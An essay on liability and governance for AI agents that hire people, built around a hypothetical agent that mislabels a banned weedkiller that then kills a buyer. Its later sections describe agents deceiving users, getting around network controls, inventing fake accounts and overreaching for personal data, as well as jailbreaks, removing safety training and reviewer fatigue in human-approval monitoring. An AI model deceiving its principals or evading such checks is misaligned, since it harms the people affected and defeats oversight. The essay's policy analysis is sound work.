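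To convict Sam as an accomplice, the prosecution would have to show that he knew the essential facts that made the delivery a crime. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If the tin had leaked and burned Sam's hand, and the agent had offered him double the pay to stop asking questions, he would find it much harder to argue that he didn't know.

An innocent agent may still have to stand trial, as the driver in the Leyton arson did. In *R v Cogan and Leak*, a husband led a friend to believe that his wife consented to sex. A jury convicted the friend, and the Court of Appeal later quashed the conviction. Krook cites the case but incorrectly writes that prosecutors did not charge the friend.

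In a civil claim, the family would have to show that Sam was careless, which would be hard if the tin looked ordinary. Krook thinks courts may gradually require hired workers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. His example is a worker who accepts a huge transfer of money for an agent without asking why.

### The user

When someone acts through an innocent agent, the law holds whoever arranged the act responsible. The husband arranged it in the apple case, but in Sam's case a program did, and Ruth, who had set the program to work, knew nothing about the poison.

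She wouldn't be an accessory either. An accessory is someone who encourages or helps another person to commit a crime, and English courts can punish them as if they had committed it themselves. The help or encouragement can be slight. Krook cites a Court of Appeal example in which a man says he will kill another man's wife and the husband answers "oh goody". But an accessory has to intend to help or encourage the crime, and Ruth intended only to sell some old tins.

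If she had been grossly careless, prosecutors could consider manslaughter, but that requires an obvious and serious risk of death. Selling a banned pesticide may also be a lesser offence that requires no guilty mind. Otherwise there may be a responsibility gap, where harm is done but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 when writing about machines whose makers can neither predict nor fully control their behaviour.

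Whether Ruth is liable in civil law depends on how carefully she used the agent. Kolt uses agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, to understand the problem, but does not claim that it applies directly to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

If Ruth had hired a human assistant, she would be liable for wrongs that she had authorised or later approved. An assistant has to interpret instructions reasonably, and "as much as it can get" could not reasonably be read as permission to mislabel poison. She would also be liable for her own negligence in choosing or supervising the assistant. With the agent, such negligence might include turning off an option to review each listing before publication, to save time.

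Kolt warns against copying these rules too closely. In agency law, a principal with less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for what it does. Applied to software, this rule could reward users and companies for supervising their agents less. Liability is also usually limited to foreseeable harm, a limit that is difficult to apply when the agent's behaviour is hard to predict.

Air Canada has already tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said. In 2022, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay it and later argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The ruling concerned a few hundred dollars and a chatbot on the company's own website, so it gives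 only limited guidance about an agent that secretly breaks rules while working for a private user.

### Krook's scenarios

Krook introduces three situations in which responsibility may disappear. In the first, a user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. For example, someone tells an agent, "Make me lots of money," and later discovers it has hired people to run a pyramid scheme. In the second, nobody can identify the user or establish what they wanted. In the third, a user gives a criminal task to a team of agents, which hire people who each know only part of the plan. He later adds two more situations, one with a single user who intends a crime and one with a group of users who have no clear leader.

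His conclusions about criminal liability are:

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond a lawful goal | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User intends a crime | Liable | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
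| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook also includes the agent itself, which is never liable, bringing the total to 20 outcomes. He finds a party clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten, and not liable in nine. He takes this as evidence that the law needs reform.

The count makes the problem look larger than it is. Five of the nine "not liable" outcomes are for the AI agent, which no court can currently convict. Some scenarios are also more common than others, and a gap exists only when every party in a scenario escapes liability. If Ruth had told the agent to poison the buyer, there would be no gap, because she would be guilty however many other parties were innocent.

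The gap may be wider on one point than Krook suggests. He writes that a user who intends one crime may be responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible, and relies on a 1985 case, *Chan Wing-siu*. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. A jury may now treat foresight only as evidence that an accessory intended the crime. If a user sends an agent to steal data and foresees that it might also threaten the owner, that foresight alone wouldn't make the user an accessory to the threat.

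The first scenario, which is also Ruth's, is the strongest evidence for a gap in criminal law. The buyer's family might still get compensation under civil law, most of which Krook's table leaves out.

### The developer

The company that built the agent might argue that it only supplied a tool and that other people's choices caused the death. Lawyers call a later act that breaks the chain of causation an intervening act. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who prepared a syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter, because the user freely and knowingly chose to inject it.

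Sam made no such choice, because he didn't know what he was carrying. Civil courts have long been able to hold someone liable for harm that passes through an unsuspecting intermediary. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The bottle was opaque, so the café could not have seen the snail. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, even though a friend had bought her the drink.

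The developer would have a stronger argument if Ruth had jailbroken the agent by using prompts designed to get past its safeguards. Krook would allow this defence only if the jailbreak was sophisticated, so that a company could not rely on weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them.

Otherwise the family would have to prove that the developer was negligent. One test, known from American cases and disputed by many lawyers, asks whether:

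probability of harm × size of harm > cost of preventing it

Suppose a developer could check its agents' listings against lists of banned goods for $20,000 a year. If the check would prevent a 1% annual chance of a $5 million loss, it would save an expected $50,000 a year, and leaving it out looks negligent. The test compares the harm with the cost of the missing precaution. Krook worries that developers will point to the benefits of AI, such as a possible cure for cancer, but checking weedkiller listings would not delay that.

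Internal test results could show whether the developer knew that its agents mislabelled goods. Evidence that the developer followed accepted industry practice would help its defence, unless the practice was illogical. Prosecuting a company for a crime that requires intent is harder, since British courts have traditionally looked for a guilty mind among the company's most senior people. Krook prefers an Australian approach called systems intentionality, in which a court infers the company's state of mind from its policies and procedures. A firm that repeatedly released agents without testing them could then be found reckless even if no director had foreseen this death.

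### What California and the EU have changed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Ruth and the developer could therefore both face a claim without being able to use that defence.

AB 316 does not make either of them automatically liable. The family would still have to prove its case, and the defendants could dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The foreseeability argument may bring back part of the excuse that the law rules out, because a developer can say that nobody could have expected this behaviour and never use the word "autonomous". The law does not affect criminal charges.

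The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is stricter on manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

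The directive deals with several of the difficulties in Ruth's case:

- If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively hard to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's log.
- The manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The developer couldn't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to Sam.

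A developer may still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence could matter for agents, because their developers often say they can't predict everything an agent will do. In this case it looks weak, because a simple test with banned goods might have exposed the problem.

The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. It would cover an illness caused by an agent's threats, but not distress short of illness. It also covers damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, except property used only for work and data used professionally. Someone whose agent deleted the family photographs could claim compensation, but the business database that Replit's agent deleted would not be covered. Privacy violations, discrimination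 and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves, so many rights violations by digital-only agents are left to other laws.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A person injured by an agent built on such software might have no claim against those developers, though a company that sold the model inside the agent could still be liable.

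Member states have until the same date in December to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a draft law in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't sue a private company on the basis of the directive alone. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

If a court reasoned about Ruth as the Ninth Circuit did about Amazon's customers, it might treat the false listing as hers. But she never asked for a false listing, and that narrow ruling doesn't settle who is liable for a death nobody intended.

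### The platform

The marketplace that carried the listing and the gig website that supplied Sam both helped the tin reach the buyer. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often protects websites from liability for what other people post, so it could protect the marketplace from a claim about the false description.

A company that handles the goods may be more exposed to liability than a gig website that only introduced Ruth's agent to Sam. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intention or carelessness, for a laptop battery that allegedly exploded. Another firm had sold the battery through Amazon's site, but Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it in its own packaging.

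Kolt suggests a practical way to divide liability among several companies and users. He would ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In this case the answers would be roughly:

| Party | Ability to prevent the death | Ability to compensate the family |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | Low, unless the tin looked suspicious | Usually low |
| User | Moderate, by checking the listings | Limited to savings and insurance |
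| Developer | High, by testing the agent and blocking such sales | Usually high |
| Marketplace | Moderate, by screening photographs | Usually high |
| Gig website | Low, unless it inspects parcels | Varies |

By these criteria, the developer should usually pay the most, and the marketplace should pay a share if its screening was poor. But if a company has to pay simply because it is rich, users may have less reason to be careful, so Kolt's question about prevention should carry more weight than his question about resources.

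He also considers whether specialised agents should meet a higher standard of care than general ones, as human specialists do. An agent sold for trading chemicals, for example, should recognise a banned weedkiller. But a higher standard could discourage large developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller firms with less money for safety.

### Should Sam pay anyway?

To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers when a risk is common knowledge. He would also create an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards. He proposes that developers face new forms of corporate liability, and strict liability when an agent creates a systemic risk to society, such as an attack on public infrastructure.

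The case for strict liability is that it encourages people to be careful and spares the victim from proving what someone knew. It works fairly well for a chemical manufacturer, which controls its plant, understands the danger better than its neighbours do and can buy insurance. Sam has none of these advantages. He can refuse a suspicious parcel, but however careful he is, he could not know that an ordinary-looking tin contains the wrong liquid.

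A worker who understood the rule might refuse every job from an agent. His expected cost per job is:

chance that the job is harmful × amount he would owe

As an invented example, suppose one job in 10,000 went badly wrong and cost the worker $500,000. The expected cost would be $50 a job, twice the median price of $25 on RentAHuman in February. A small chance of ruin can outweigh the pay for harmless work. Workers who didn't know the rule or badly needed the money would still accept such jobs, and the agent could hire them.

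Krook's common-knowledge limit on liability helps less than it seems to. If it means that everyone knows agents send dangerous goods under false names, a courier who asks no questions may already be negligent. If it means only that people know agents sometimes cause harm, liability would extend to almost every job. Krook calls for strict liability only in his introduction and conclusion, and his detailed discussion of hired workers supports a narrower rule based on knowledge and reasonable care. That rule is fairer and would still cover a worker who deliberately avoids learning the facts.

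Strict liability for workers would do the most damage when the user is anonymous. Krook acknowledges that the worker may then be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police an incentive to find a way to hold him responsible. Because strict liability requires no proof of knowledge, the least informed person involved would be easy to convict. A better rule could give a worker a defence if he had made reasonable checks, as English food law does for sellers of unsafe food.

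Krook's case for strict liability is stronger when applied to users like Ruth, who chose to use an agent and benefited from the sale. He compares an agent to an animal that escapes its keeper, but a keeper's liability depends on the kind of animal. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable even if that tiger has never hurt anyone, whereas the keeper of a dog is generally liable only if he knew of its dangerous characteristics. If Parliament treated agents like dogs, Ruth would escape liability for her agent's first bad sale. Treating all agents like tigers would make her liable, but it would impose the same strict liability on someone whose agent only books restaurants.

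The proposed offence of bypassing safeguards would not apply to Ruth, because she did not bypass any. As Krook recognises, it could also deter researchers who jailbreak models to find their weaknesses. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the offence to people with a harmful purpose.

### The agent as a legal actor

No court could convict the agent in Ruth's case, although it was the only party that had identified the poison. It is not a legal person and owns nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents legal actors, which would have duties under the law even if they had no rights. They also want the law to require developers to design agents that refuse illegal acts, especially in government and other high-stakes work. They argue that if a knife could recognise a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

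Krook describes this as a lesser form of legal personhood, but O'Keefe and colleagues say it requires no personhood at all. Krook also objects that nobody could punish an agent effectively. If a court banned one copy, the user could open another, and banning the whole model would also ban copies that had done nothing wrong. This is a strong objection to relying on punishment, but a weaker one to O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, which is to design agents not to commit the crime and to place obligations on the people who build and use them.

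Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, so a court would have to decide what an agent "knew" or "intended". O'Keefe and colleagues suggest looking at the information it received, its instructions, its written reasoning and, eventually, measurements of its internal workings. In Ruth's case, the log is good evidence that the agent had identified the weedkiller and mislabelled it to avoid the ban. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, so a log that showed no knowledge or intent would be weak evidence that the agent had none.

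A simpler solution would be to treat an agent as breaking the law whenever a human doing the same thing would break it. O'Keefe (2025), who co-wrote the proposal, calls this the fictive approach in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* and argues that it will become harder to apply as agents become less like people. Suppose one copy of Ruth's agent had identified the weedkiller and another had written the listing without receiving that information. No single human could do this, and a court would have to decide whether to treat the copies as one actor. Giving agents actual duties wouldn't answer that question, but it would let judges develop rules for it.

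Giving AI agents actual legal duties could also help victims sue. An employer is often liable for an employee's civil wrongs, but only if the employee has committed one. O'Keefe points out that an AI agent without duties can't commit such a wrong, so a court couldn't hold its principal liable in this way without inventing a legal fiction.

The duties alone would not compensate the buyer's family, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim their proposal should change existing liability rules. They intend it partly for areas where those rules are weak, such as government work, where officials and the state often have immunity. In the Robodebt scheme, for example, a law-following agent would have had to refuse to issue the unlawful debts.

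This assumes that developers can build agents that recognise the law and obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Newer models are much more capable, but legal knowledge would not have protected the buyer, because the agent in the example knew about the ban and got around it. An agent that refused every request of doubtful legality would also turn away customers whose requests were unusual but lawful.

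### How much can engineering do?

Desai and Riedl think applying agency law directly is the wrong way to manage AI agents, because software doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as people do. They treat the law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering that prevents them. In Ruth's case, an API could require a product code for every chemical, or the agent could explain each proposed sale before making it, which would have let her stop the sale if the explanation mentioned the weedkiller.

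Existing business practice can also settle who bears the loss in many smaller disputes, without a new theory of responsibility. Desai and Riedl cite a shop founder whose AI tools quoted wrong prices to customers. He honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

They also find that computer scientists have neglected an agent's duty of loyalty to its principal, and they want developers to include it in training. This would protect Ruth better than it would protect the buyer. An agent loyal only to her might still hide the weedkiller if it expected nobody to find out. Kolt's view is more useful here because he argues that agents should also respect the interests of people they don't work for.

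Product codes and explanations would prevent many honest mistakes, but both rely on the agent to describe the goods truthfully. An agent that had decided to describe the weedkiller as patio cleaner could enter the code for patio cleaner and give Ruth the same false explanation. To catch this, the marketplace would need to check the photograph independently or have someone inspect the tin before Sam collected it.

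## How can software-only agents be governed before harm occurs?

Compensation would come too late for the man who bought Ruth's weedkiller. Somebody had to stop the sale to save him, and the developer, Ruth and the marketplace each had a chance to stop it. Regulators can require companies to take precautions against such sales, provided the rules cover software-only agents.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to software-only agents. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definition of an AI system, which includes software whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover agents, which are not a separate category. It describes these views as preliminary.

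The Act's definition of a serious incident also covers AI systems without a body. It includes any incident in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly" matters for agents that act through couriers and shops. The definition also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

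The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some are products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices, or safety parts of such products. Others are systems intended by their providers for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure and employment, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028.

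Employment is the area most relevant to agents that hire people. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says a tool that ranks or shortlists applicants can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. An agent that interviews baristas for a café in Stockholm would therefore probably count as high-risk from December 2027. An agent that chooses workers on a gig website might too, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* covers people who provide services as well as employees.

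An agent used to break into a power station is harder to classify. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. The intruder in Monterrey used general-purpose models that were not sold for running a waterworks. If the same attack had happened in Europe, the critical-infrastructure category would probably not have covered those models.

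The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify more general-purpose agents as high-risk. If a company advertises an agent for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't help if the company's advertising promoted the excluded use. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a recruiting agent into several smaller ones, because the Commission would assess agents that feed the same decision as one system. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

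The Act also regulates the models that agents run on. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities, must manage that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The European Commission (2025) distinguishes this reporting duty from the one for high-risk systems. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model has systemic risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that data protection, cybersecurity and product liability laws apply to agents at the same time.

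### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with much larger disasters. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, gives the definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

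- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model with no body could do all of these. The wording on crimes also makes it less important whether software can have a guilty mind, because the conduct is judged as if a human had committed it.

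Arson is missing from the list of crimes. If an agent hired people to burn down an empty billion-dollar factory and nobody was hurt, the fire might qualify only if the agent had also evaded someone's control. The supervision condition excludes attacks that a person directs, such as those in the GTG-1002 and Monterrey cases, unless another item on the list applies. How much supervision counts as "meaningful" is also unclear. A developer could argue that someone who clicks "approve" 200 times a day is supervising the agent, even though that person exercises little real oversight.

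SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish basic information about them and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4, the model in the TaskRabbit test, at about a fifth of the law's threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

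Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so probably the only provision that could have required OpenAI to report it is one about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to produce it. Evading a network restriction may not count as deception, so a regulator could learn about a serious warning sign from the news.

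### The companies' own thresholds

SB 53 leaves each large developer to set its own detailed thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework aimed to prevent "severe harm", which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracked three capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, High capabilities included automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical capabilities included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

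The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy based its thresholds on a model's capabilities rather than a number of casualties. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Others concerned automating AI research. Anthropic listed cyberattacks for further investigation but set no formal threshold for them.

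A model could cross any of these thresholds without a body. However, neither company had a threshold for hiring people or arranging purchases, and OpenAI had just removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracked. Companies can also change their thresholds, but under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The definitions differ enormously in scale:

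| Rule | Harm covered |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health or property |
| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

They serve different purposes, so the higher figures aren't necessarily mistakes. A company would struggle to plan for every possible injury, but a regulator can reasonably ask to hear about a single death.

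### Harm below the thresholds

The Leyton fire cost about £1.3 million and injured nobody, so an identical fire arranged by an agent would be far below the limits in SB 53 and OpenAI's framework. It would be a serious incident under the AI Act, but the Act would require a report only if the system was high-risk or the model had systemic risk.

Many small harms can also add up to a large total without any one of them reaching a threshold. If 10,000 agents each caused $200,000 in damage, the total would be $2 billion, yet there might be no single incident large enough to meet SB 53's threshold. A regulator could argue that a shared fault makes the harms one incident, but this would be harder if the agents had different owners and ran on different models.

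SB 53 can require a developer to assess an open-weight model before releasing it, but anyone can download such a model, so the developer can't take it back afterwards.

The AI Act may also not cover very simple software. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system is an AI system under the Act, which requires a system that "infers" its outputs. Robodebt, for example, divided a yearly income by 26, and a court might well decide that this isn't AI.

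### Refusals by the model

A model can stop an arson before anyone receives a message by refusing to help plan it. In February 2025, Anthropic reported testing filters that block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate for users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. On a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, that higher refusal rate would mean about 3,800 extra refusals daily, some of them to chemists and security researchers with good reasons for asking.

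Filters work best when the request itself looks dangerous, but attackers can disguise their requests. According to Anthropic, the attackers it calls GTG-1002 told Claude they were doing defensive security testing and split the attack into small tasks. Some requests need no disguise. A model has no reason to refuse a request for a library's closing time, even if the requester intends harm.

Refusals are also easy to remove from an open-weight model. Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported in 2023 undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 per model. For a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, refusals are still among the cheapest safeguards, because they protect everyone the agent might contact.

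### Permissions and spending limits

An owner can limit an agent by deciding which tools and accounts it may use. An agent that can read email but not send it can't threaten anyone by email, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. But Umang Bhatt, who studies trustworthy AI at Cambridge, points out in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* that an agent with access to an inbox may work out who knows what, who replies fastest and who is likely to comply. In Bhatt's example, an agent needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting, so it phones his mother, who knows the number and usually picks up.

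A spending limit reduces the damage from a mistaken purchase and requires no judgement about the agent's motives. It is much less useful against cheap jobs. In the February listings on RentAHuman, reconnaissance jobs had a median price of $10, so a $100 limit would pay for about ten of them. Threats and false accusations cost almost nothing. Limits on single agents also don't restrict the total:

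maximum spending = limit per agent × number of agents

A thousand agents, each with a $100 spending limit, could together spend $100,000. Someone, such as the card company, would have to add up their spending to notice.

Strict permissions also make an agent less useful. A user who has to approve every new shop may soon grant access to all of them. Permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, as OpenAI found when its agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet.

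### Human approval

An agent can ask a person before it does something risky. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an "oversight layer" made up of a monitor that detects when an action needs attention and an interface through which someone can reject the action or give the agent more information. This could stop an agent from emptying its user's bank account after an attacker has tricked it. It also creates a record of who approved what, which could help a court decide who is responsible or an insurer set a price.

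The weakness is the reviewer's attention. Chan and his co-authors warn that people may ignore warnings that come too often or are too complicated, and may trust automated systems without checking them. Bhatt gives the example of a content moderator with so many AI-flagged posts that she starts approving them by default. A simple calculation shows how more warnings can make an agent less safe:

share of harmful actions stopped = share flagged × share of those that the reviewer rejects

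An agent should ask for approval only when an action could do real harm, because too many requests can tire the reviewer. As a hypothetical example, if a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer rejects 80% of those, together they stop 72% of harmful actions. If the owner then makes the monitor flag every action, and the tired reviewer rejects only half of the harmful ones, that falls to 50%.

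A second AI system could do the checking instead. This costs money for every action, and a cheaper monitor may miss more. One reason to use a different model as the monitor is that Project Vend's two agents shared many blind spots. Chan and colleagues also doubt that companies will offer users enough control over agents if it reduces the companies' income, as letting users stop an agent from viewing advertisements could.

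Bhatt objects that developers can use approval to shift the blame to users. An agent may choose the goods and then have the user complete the checkout, so that the purchase becomes the user's responsibility. Bhatt wants the developer to stay accountable when an agent asks for confirmation mainly for this purpose. This is reasonable when the user couldn't have known what he was approving, but it would be unfair to the developer if the agent had clearly described a dangerous purchase and the user had agreed to it.

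### Agent identifiers

Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs, each of which would identify one running copy of an agent, with its particular user, tools and history. "Identity binding" would link that copy to a person or company with a verified identity. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers give customer details to criminal investigators.

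IDs could help against agents that pretend to be several people. In the British government's test, one agent invented developers to support its malicious code. If the website had required each account to have a bound ID, the maintainer might have seen that the developers' accounts all came from the same source. IDs could also link an agent to the smaller agents it creates, so investigators could connect the parts of a plan divided among them.

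An ID doesn't show that an agent is safe, so Chan and his co-authors also discuss certificates, which would let other people check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. They acknowledge that certification can fail. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did none of the checks it claimed to do, and one study found that certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

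The hardest part is getting agents to show an ID at all. A shop can't demand one only from agents, because an agent without one can pretend to be a human customer. The shop would have to check everybody or try to recognise agents by their behaviour. Chan and his colleagues suggest encouraging identification by offering agents with IDs a separate channel that has a simpler interface and higher limits on use. During an attack, the shop could close that channel and keep serving people. An honest developer would probably use the channel because it works better, but someone running a fraud would be more likely to have their agent keep posing as a human customer.

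### Screening by marketplaces

A marketplace can examine a job before any worker sees it. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect abusive listings on RentAHuman and ran them on the 303 listings they had already studied.

| Rule | Listings flagged | Reported false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Words about creating accounts | 8 | 0 |
| Signs of shared login details | 4 | 0 |
| Payment or contact outside the site | 18 | 0 |
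| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | 0 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 0 |
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 1 |
| Paying people to follow accounts | 5 | 0 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 1 |

Some listings broke more than one rule, so the separate counts add up to more than 52. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 51 of the 52 flags (98%) were correct, and that the rules caught every listing they had marked as a security concern.

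This test overstates how well the rules work because Mehta and Deshkumar had already studied the listings before writing the rules. If they noticed that fraudsters asked workers to use WhatsApp, they could write a rule that caught those fraudsters but would miss any who used another app. They point out that they finished labelling the listings first, which mostly prevented the rules from influencing the labels, but the labels could still influence the rules. The labels weren't completely independent of the rules either, because the researchers re-examined two borderline cases after the rules flagged them and then counted both as security concerns. They also left obvious test posts and spam out of the false positives.

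The number of correct flags is also uncertain. The researchers' six classes of abuse contain only 33 different listings, not 51. If those 33 were the only abusive ones, only 33 of the 52 flags (63%) would be correct. The labels are also so broad that both raters marked the request for a cold drink in Barcelona as a security concern, so one of the "correct" flags would have delayed what looks like a harmless errand.

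A better test would fix the rules first, then apply them to new listings that other people had labelled without seeing the results. The rules would probably do worse on this test, and Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful poster could evade them by rewording a request or splitting a large listing into several small ones. Even so, the rules are worth using because reviewing the listings they flag takes little time. At five minutes each, a moderator could check two weeks' worth in less than four and a half hours.

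Ordinary website security wouldn't do the same job, because it detects suspicious connections, and these requests arrived through the site's own programmatic channels with valid keys. The researchers also suggest limiting how fast each key can post and requiring human approval for listings with a high price or many places. A speed limit would slow an account like the one that typically posted every 28 seconds, but its owner could get round the limit by opening more accounts, unless the site checked who was behind them.

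### Checks by sellers and machine operators

Sellers can ask what an order is for, as DNA suppliers do. This makes more sense for poisons, explosives and other goods where a single order can kill someone. For most goods, such as flowers, it would drive away customers and prevent very little harm.

A safety limit built into a boiler or pump works no matter who sends the command, but it doesn't block a harmful command within the permitted range, such as turning off a ventilation fan that is sometimes supposed to be off. The operator could also disconnect a machine from the internet, but would then have to send someone to adjust it, perhaps at night and over a long distance.

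If nobody stops an order, there may still be time to cancel it. Chan and colleagues call for "rollbacks", ways to void or undo an agent's actions, and note that banks already reverse fraudulent payments. A rollback can't undo an injury, but cancelling the weedkiller sale before Sam delivered it would have prevented one. Sellers may resist rollbacks because they make sales less certain, and users may supervise their agents less if they expect somebody else to fix the mistakes.

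### Telling workers about their employer

Bhatt wants the law to require that workers know when an AI agent is directing them. He also proposes a minimum pay rate and a right to refuse tasks that are unsafe or invade someone's privacy. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that marketplaces show whether each job came through the website, an API or MCP. RentAHuman's existing label was no use to workers in February because it marked nearly every requester as human.

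Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has generally given people a right to know when they are talking to an AI system, according to the European Commission's explanation of how the Act applies to agents. This should cover an agent that interviews someone by phone, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only posts a listing and accepts a photograph.

Disclosure doesn't tell a worker what the photograph is for. Bhatt's other main proposal could help with this by requiring agents to log every request to a person, including whom they asked, what they asked and how they used the answer. An auditor who saw that one agent had requested photographs of a building, its closing time and the guard's name could recognise a plan that none of the three workers could see. The auditor would miss the plan if three unconnected agents made the requests, unless IDs linked the agents to the same user.

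Bhatt would also limit how many people an agent can contact in an hour. He mentions a user whose agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. With a limit of five calls an hour, this would take at least 16 hours, and the user might decide he didn't need the information. The limit would need exceptions for emergencies, such as when an agent is trying to find a doctor for its user.

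### Privacy and evasion

A complete log of an agent's requests would contain personal information about people who never chose to use the agent. In Bhatt's example, the log would record that the mother knows her son's Social Security number, a fact that would be useful to a thief. Bhatt would let people inspect and challenge what an agent has inferred about them, but someone would have to contact them first. A safer log would leave out the answers to the requests, delete old entries and be open to an auditor only after a complaint.

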